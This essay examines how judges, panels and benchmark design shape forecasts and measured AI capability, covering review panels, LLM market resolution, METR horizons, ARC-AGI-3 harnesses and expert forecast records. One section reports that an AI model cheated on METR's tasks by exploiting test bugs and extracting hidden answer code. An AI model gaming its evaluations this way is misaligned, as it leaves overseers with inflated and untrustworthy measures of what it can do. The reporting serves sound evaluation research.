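Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to the 2014 NeurIPS review scores, adjusting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous. About half of the remaining variation came from a score common to all of a paper's reviewers, and half from individual reviewers' opinions. If those opinions were independent, the average scores of two groups of three reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation between the two committees that reviewed the same papers was 0.55. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, so their opinions were not fully independent.

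### Second opinions on skin samples

*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) used data from 187 US pathologists, who each examined 48 of 240 skin samples and sorted them into five categories, from ordinary moles to thicker invasive melanomas. Three experienced pathologists had already examined every sample separately and then agreed on a reference diagnosis for each.

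Individual pathologists disagreed with the reference diagnosis 47.9% of the time. This is probably much higher than in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult samples. They calculated that the disagreement rate would fall only to 44.8% if a second pathologist checked every diagnosis and a third settled disagreements. If all three chose different categories, the middle one counted.

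The small improvement came entirely from diagnoses that were too severe, which fell from 6.3% to 3.1%. Diagnoses that were too mild stayed at about 42%. Pathologists mostly didn't repeat each other's overly severe diagnoses, but they often made the same overly mild ones. When most judges make the same mistake, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single judge is. For moderately abnormal moles, second opinions raised the share of diagnoses that were too mild from 63% to 66%.

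The reference diagnosis was itself the judgement of a panel of three experienced pathologists, and the data can't rule out that they were too severe and the others were right. Whichever group was right, asking more pathologists of the same kind wouldn't have made the two groups agree.

Second opinions helped far more in *External quality assessment (EQA) program*, a study of breast cancer tests in China. They raised agreement with the reference scores from 81% to 91%, which cut the error rate by about half. So the benefit of a panel has to be measured for each task and can't be inferred from a high error rate among individuals.

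Piepkorn and colleagues also found that pathologists had a fairly good sense of when they needed help. They wanted a second opinion on 43% of samples, and getting one only in those cases reduced errors to 45.5%, about three quarters of the improvement from getting one on every sample.

### Language models as judges

Language models are cheap enough to decide every case several times. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket contracts. They asked each model about each contract three times and used its most common answer. Agreement with the final decisions of UMA's token holders ranged from 71.43% for a search version of GPT-4o to 89.58% for DeepSeek V3.1.

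This measures agreement with voters, not with the truth. A model that correctly said there was no mineral deal would have lost a point. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but if that instruction was the only safeguard, some answers may have come from reports of the verdict. They also don't say how many contracts ended in yes, so a reader can't calculate kappa. If half did, 89.58% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.79. If only 15% did, and the model said yes equally often, kappa would be about 0.59.

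A model's consistency across repeated runs is even weaker evidence. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on 86% of contracts, compared with 64% for the ordinary version, but the ordinary version agreed with UMA more often, at 78%.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them a few months later. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and one running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in if they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found that the system had resolved four of them wrongly. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

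Two of the four errors were wrong yes-or-no answers. In the other two, the system answered questions it should have annulled (cancelled without an answer). The expert thought three of the 100 questions should be annulled. At that rate, the full set would contain about 45 such questions, but the system annulled only five, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Adding more Gemini agents wouldn't have fixed this, because they all tended not to annul questions.

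Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions were flawed enough to need annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The lower rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that their questions are better, because the interval around their estimate (1.1% to 8.4%) includes the Metaculus rate and the two rates come from different questions. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of their questions called 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

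### A panel of three models

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether a panel of different models would do better than a single model. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta answered 1,189 questions from Kalshi, using the same search results. Kalshi's own decisions served as the correct answers. Each model was right about 82% of the time, and a majority vote was right 82.9% of the time. The vote would have been right about 91% of the time if the models' mistakes had been independent.

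The models were usually wrong on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten search results mentioned it, so all three models predicted he wouldn't. Giving every model the same evidence made it easier to compare their reasoning, but it also caused some shared mistakes. Voting might improve accuracy more if each model searched separately.

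In another version, the models read one another's arguments before giving a final answer, and accuracy fell to 76.1%. Kota blames persuasive but wrong arguments, but his figures don't support this as the main cause. After reading the arguments, the models changed only 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two answers, but the panel got about 80 more questions wrong, so most of the difference must have arisen before the models saw any arguments.

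Disagreement between the models was a useful warning, as the majority was right 88% of the time when all three agreed and 58% of the time when they split. But the models agreed so often that more than half of the panel's errors, 114 out of 203, were unanimous. Confidence helped to identify some of these errors, since unanimous answers with high average confidence were right 97.9% of the time. Such answers covered 47% of the questions. A platform could settle those questions automatically and send the rest to people, although Kota chose the confidence cutoff and measured its accuracy on the same questions.

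### Why tests on routine questions look too good

A model's overall error rate can be low even if its error rate on vague questions is high, and the same is true of Polymarket's overall dispute rate. A model that is wrong on 2% of clear questions and 30% of vague ones would have an error rate of 2.6% on a test in which 2% of the questions are vague, but 16% on disputes if half of them are about vague questions.

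Bosse and colleagues removed vague questions. Their system began with 14,073 candidates, kept only those that language models rated "great" for clarity and very certain to be resolvable, and had 1,499 left after removing duplicates. This filtering makes sense for a set of test questions, but the 4.9% error rate therefore applies to questions that language models had already judged easy to interpret.

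Accuracy varies widely even among questions that nobody filtered this way. When it weighted votes by confidence, Kota's panel was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. He also cites a 2025 study by Chainlink in which a single model was right on 99.7% of sports questions and 84.3% of political ones. Some of the difference comes from missing evidence rather than vague wording. A question about the price of bitcoin at a particular minute is clear, but the answer can be hard to find with an ordinary web search.

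It is also hard to exclude vague questions in advance. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket contracts, half of which had led to disputes, and asked which would. The models were right 40% to 57% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes depend more on events than on wording. The models may instead be unable to recognise wording that people will later argue about.

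A model's error rate is hard to define on the vaguest questions. If the rules allow two reasonable answers, a model can be marked wrong just because the person checking it preferred the other one. To tell these cases from real errors, several experts would have to answer the same questions separately. If the experts agree with one another only 75% of the time, a model that agrees with each of them 75% of the time is about as consistent with them as they are with each other.

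## How evaluators' choices set measured AI capability

Forecasters like to bet on AI benchmark scores because software can mark thousands of answers without human judgement. People still choose the tasks, write the answer key and decide what help the model gets. These choices can change a score as much as a year or more of technical progress, so anyone forecasting the score has to forecast these choices too.

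### How human working time becomes one number

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If METR has no reliable times for a task, an expert usually estimates its length.

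The AI model then tries each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to the results, which can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. Together these imply a β of about 0.6, which is a shallow curve. It gives the model an 81% chance on a one-hour task and still a 40% chance on a 24-hour task.

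When the fitted curve is shallow, the 50% horizon is sensitive to results on tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon itself. METR tried replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and the correction lowered these horizons by up to 20%.

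The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and these long tasks matter most for the newest models. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human testers were a small and biased sample. If they all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would stay the same, so this objection weakens claims about what a model can do today more than claims about how fast models are improving.

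Changing the tasks can alter the trend too. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. For the same models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The new estimates mostly lay within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

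### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on a more obvious judgement. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

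| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The range can be so wide because of the shape of the curve. Suppose a model has the same β as Opus 4.6, and the curve passes through its success rate on 16-hour tasks. If that rate is 45%, the horizon is about 11 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the rate to 85%, the horizon becomes 288 hours, although the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. With horizons doubling every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half.

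METR's usual rule is the most sensible of the three for measuring whether a model can do the work, because an answer obtained by cheating is no evidence that it can. But the rule can underestimate a model that would have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids assuming that the model would otherwise have failed, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might raise a model's time horizon under the usual rule without any change to the model.

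METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. A contract on whether Sol's horizon exceeded 24 hours would have resolved "no" under the usual rule and "yes" under the others. It might also have had no outcome, because METR's policy is to publish only estimates it can stand behind.

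Language models, keyword searches and manual checks flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers make the final decision. Outsiders can refit METR's curves with its public data and code, but they can't rerun most of the tasks, which are private. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

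### Tests and ordinary work

In November 2026, METR published new measurements that added much longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

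OpenAI's internal results look quite different. Its *Research acceleration*, also from November, estimates that in October the company's agents, working on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, less than a tenth of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

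Naam is right that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks is poor evidence about a week of office work, but "wrong" is too strong a word for a measure that METR describes as covering self-contained tasks with clear success criteria. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. OpenAI's figure also depends on the choice of tasks. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An equal mix would give a success rate of 52%, and a mix with four coding tasks for every monitoring task would give 36%.

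OpenAI made these estimates about its own agents and its own staff's work, and outsiders can't repeat them. But the estimates cover work that its researchers needed done, which a public benchmark can only approximate.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from tests that used different harnesses (the software that passes information between a model and a test).

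The standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The amount of reasoning mattered much less than the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
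|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of a long game. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

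OpenAI's objection is reasonable, since a person playing these games remembers what they were thinking one move ago, and customers use the models with these features switched on. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the standard harness, because it wants to compare models under identical conditions and believes an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. The two harnesses measure different things, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between them.

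TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still about an eightfold improvement. OpenAI gave only the 99.9% figure in the opening of its launch announcement.

Software scores ARC-AGI-3, so no individual result depends on anyone's opinion. Outsiders can play the public games and use ARC Prize's open testing code, but they can't rerun the semi-private games behind the official scores. Unofficial scores can also be far from official ones. Strands Agents, which makes tools for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 using Strands' own harness, while the official score is 30.16%. If a contract's only condition is that a model "score 90% on ARC-AGI-3", whoever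 resolves it has to make the most important choice, which is which score to use.

### When the answer key is wrong

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, but in May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch released a corrected version in June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru.

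An answer key with mistakes is an unreliable judge in the first section's sense. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the problems, but the key is wrong for 30% of them, including 30% of those the model can solve. The model then scores 56%, because only 70% of its correct answers match the key. In the hardest group, Tier 4, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If the key had been wrong on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. The actual maximum was probably higher, since some errors may have been in a problem's wording rather than its answer.

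Digital Applied (2026) reports Epoch's finding that the corrections raised scores generally but left the ranking of models largely unchanged. The old scores were therefore more reliable for comparing models than for judging how much mathematics any of them could do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. A forecaster who compared this with a score on the original problems would mistake some of the effect of the corrections for progress.

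OpenAI also has a stake in FrontierMath, because it supports the project financially. The problems are unpublished, which helps keep them out of training data but stops outsiders from checking the answers. Epoch AI runs another test on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Where Epoch has published a solution in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check, anyone can verify it without trusting Epoch or the developer. But Epoch chose the budget, so a failure shows only that the model didn't find a proof within those limits.

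Code tests have similar problems. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real software bugs, and hidden tests check the results. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024, after software developers had screened out unsuitable problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the full set. If those tests rejected every ordinary correct solution, a programmer who solved every problem but couldn't guess the tests' hidden requirements would score about 84%.

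OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them pass even a faulty test. Faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so the net error is hard to estimate. OpenAI sells coding models, so it had an interest in which benchmark people used, but outsiders can check this audit more easily than most because the bugs and tests are public.

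### Why use human judgement at all?

Evaluators could avoid some of these disputes by testing only what software can check, but they would miss much of what people want to know. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software scores it. Code can pass every test and still be too confusing or incomplete for a colleague to use.

METR's November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Either weakness would have been hard to show with an automatic test, but other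 researchers might have had different standards for a useful evaluation.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, applies this approach to ordinary professional work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include preparing legal briefs, engineering plans and slides. Experts from the same occupation read the request and compare an AI model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of comparisons.

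GDPval's headline score depends on how the evaluator counts ties. A model that wins 40% of comparisons with professionals, ties 15% and loses 45% scores 55% if ties count as wins, but 47.5% if they count as half-wins. Appearance can matter too, since OpenAI found that Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while its own GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Experts gave the same verdict about 71% of the time, so a small lead on GDPval may not show that one model is better than another.

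OpenAI has a stake in the results because it both designed the test and competes in it, although it did publish a result in which a rival came first. It also released 220 of the tasks. Outsiders can hire their own experts to repeat the comparisons, but this costs far more than running a program, and different experts may prefer different work.

### Ranking models by popular vote

LMArena lets anyone judge. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into ratings, in which a model rated D points above another should win a share

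1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their contests, leaving ties aside. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The method covers an enormous range of requests, including jokes and personal advice that have no correct answer. But users often can't tell whether a confident answer is true, and they may favour long or attractively formatted ones. LMArena offers a version of its ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

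In 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena's ranking favoured large developers. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data from users' votes.

Choosing the highest-rated of many versions of a model inflates its rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 such ratings will be about 20 points too high on average, enough to predict a 53% win rate against an equally good model. New votes after release would gradually remove this error, but not any advantage the developer gained by using private tests to learn what voters like. In that case the model would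 really be more popular, though not necessarily more capable.

LMArena replied that its testing policy was public and open to every developer, and that developers who submit fewer models aren't being treated unfairly. It disputed some of the figures and said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try. Its point about equal access is reasonable, but a small laboratory doesn't have the resources to submit 27 versions. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

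The Llama 4 launch showed that a rating can be misleading. Meta advertised second place on LMArena for an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people couldn't download. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy didn't match what it expected from developers, and changed the policy. Outsiders can recalculate ratings from the votes LMArena releases, but they can't repeat the voting with the same users.

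### Anthropic's research and its own models

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and nobody outside the company can repeat them without access to its internal records. Any such share also depends on how the rater divides the work into tasks. If Claude led 26 of 100 one-hour tasks and none of ten 40-hour tasks, it would have led 24% of the tasks but only 5% of the hours.

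The outside group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that by October 2026 the capabilities of the company's models on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own benchmark index implied 1.9 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

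METR's access didn't make its conclusion reproducible. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

The exact number matters because Anthropic has set a threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity within its AI development. In August, the company said it didn't believe it had reached that point.

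METR's estimate is so close to the threshold that the answer depends on which definitions are used. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so the speed-up from AI alone is 1.8 times, just short of the threshold. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.6 times. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a different baseline would lower the estimate.

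Anthropic has competing interests in the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a high number could impress investors, but crossing the threshold would commit it to expensive precautions. Someone forecasting when Anthropic will announce that it has crossed the threshold therefore has to predict how fast the research is going, which baseline the company will use and how it will weigh those interests.

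## The record of AI capability forecasts

Most public AI forecasts are for years that haven't arrived yet, so there are few results to check them against. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months forecasting nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025.

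### Four surprises from 2022

AI did much better than either group expected on three benchmarks and in one competition. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The competition was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

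| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 3 in 100,000 if the superforecasters' probabilities were correct, and about 1 in 500 if the experts' were. But the outcomes weren't independent, since a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all four misses, which makes them closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

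The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Adjusting every technology forecast toward faster progress to correct the AI ones would have made these two worse.

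Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Individuals did no better than a forecast of no change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. A forecast of no change would have been inaccurate on AI benchmarks, where scores were rising fast. Taking the median couldn't correct the underestimate of AI progress either, because most forecasters shared it.

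### Shorter forecasts

Shorter-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on the RE-Bench and FrontierMath benchmarks and fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some respondents had argued that Cybench looked hard but had not checked how quickly scores were already rising. The OSWorld result later changed from 66.3% to 72.6%, so a forecast's measured error can change long after the forecast is made.

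The LEAP panel of AI experts has a worse record so far. On the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes from recent results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

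The forecast for FrontierMath looks like another miss. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030 on the benchmark's three easier tiers. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier. Epoch AI had corrected many of the benchmark's problems since the forecast, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a model that solved nearly all of the hardest problems would be unlikely to score below 75% on the easier ones.

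In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

That is within the range people expected, but it arrived nearly eight months early. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December implies a doubling time of about seven months. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, which would bring it to about six hours by December.

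The median expert also gave an eight-hour horizon a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. At the pace the experts' own forecasts implied, a doubling every seven months, it would arrive in the second half of 2027. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. Superforecasters said 2028, which fits their other forecast much better.

### Who graded the Olympiad answers?

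Software can mark most benchmarks, but people grade the proofs that Olympiad contestants write, awarding up to seven points for each of six problems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

Both models got full marks on five problems and nothing on the sixth, for a total of 35 points, and losing a single point would have meant silver instead of gold. Suppose a model produces five proofs that look complete, and a grader has a 5% chance of finding a flaw worth a point in each. The model keeps all 35 points with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. If a stricter grader has a 10% chance per proof, that falls to 59%. Forecasters therefore need to consider how strict the grader will be, even if they know exactly how good the proofs are.

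Forecasters in the tournament predicted the year in which AI would "win a gold medal", and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted gold-level performance. This was an easy decision because official coordinators had graded one of the two entries. If OpenAI had been the only entrant, someone would have had to decide whether graders chosen by the company were good enough. A question about the 2026 contest could have avoided this by accepting only official scores, but it would then have resolved "no" for a company that solved every problem and never submitted its answers.

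### What reciprocal scoring added

For forecasts about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, but their scores depended on how well they predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and experts. Rose Hadshar reports, in a post written with the institute, that superforecasters scored better than experts. In both groups, people with better scores tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe.

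The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Among the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores, the medians were 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the latter figure comes from only five people.

The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, so the advantage doesn't establish that better forecasters were less worried. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This mistake would have lowered their reciprocal scores even if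 they were right about AI.

Reciprocal scoring also couldn't have corrected the underestimate of AI progress. Suppose the institute had used it for the Olympiad question, and one participant thought gold by 2025 was 30% likely but expected the median superforecaster to say 2.3%. She would have earned a perfect score by predicting 2.3%, and so would someone who believed 2.3%. Her 30% would still have been on record, because participants stated their own forecasts separately. But an organiser who gave more weight to people with good reciprocal scores would have moved toward the forecasts of the superforecasters, who did worse than the AI experts on all four AI outcomes.

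Hadshar notes, however, that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-range risks. So far, neither measure helps much in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

### Asking one philosopher

One of the tournament's questions was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The median forecasts of the five AI experts who answered were 9%, 46% and 87%.

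According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the standard deviation of forecasts on this question fell by 42% among superforecasters over months of discussion but roughly tripled among AI experts. There were so few experts that one or two of them changing their forecasts could have caused the increase.

A single named judge makes forecasting easier in some ways. Forecasters can read what Bostrom has written, and he could share most of the private information about his standards by publishing a list of what he would count as AGI. But one person can change his mind or be slow to announce it. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question about his opinion in 2100 also needs a rule for choosing a successor.

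### A vote that may take until 2065

LEAP uses a majority of its own panel instead of a single judge. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with AGI defined roughly as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If they do agree, the median forecast for when is 2050.

The 2050 date often quoted as the experts' forecast for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that the vote never happens. Multiplying the forecast of whether the vote will happen by the forecast of when gives a 20% chance of a yes vote by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they treat the median answers as if they came from one person.

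Nobody knows who will be on the LEAP panel for a vote in 2030, let alone one in 2050. LEAP began with 339 experts, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents it as a three-year project, so someone would have to reassemble the panel for either vote. Members who retire or lose interest will need replacements, and the choice of replacements can decide the outcome. Suppose 45% of the existing members think AGI exists. If the organisers replace a random fifth of the panel with people of whom 75% think so, the share becomes 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 75%, or 51%. The panel would then have a majority for yes without any change in AI or in anyone's opinion.

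The institute has dealt with this problem on a smaller scale. Nine months after the first wave, it asked again how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. It compared only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so new members couldn't have caused any change in the averages. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The same method would work for votes a few years apart, but few of today's members will still be answering surveys in 2065.

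Standards can shift as well as membership. The definition sensibly fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so AI doesn't have to keep up with professionals who use AI. By 2050, though, panelists won't be able to test AI against professionals from 2025, and some of the occupations may no longer exist. They will have to rely on old records or their memories. People who have used capable AI for decades may be harder to impress, or they may find it obvious that AGI arrived long ago.

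Even the current wording could cause confusion. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describes the AGI question as one about the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is much harder than beating someone in the top tenth of a profession. A future panelist who remembered only the footnote could reasonably vote no when the full definition called for yes.

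### What does 30% of a panel mean?

In 2025, LEAP asked what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress at the end of 2030, and the question caused a public dispute. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

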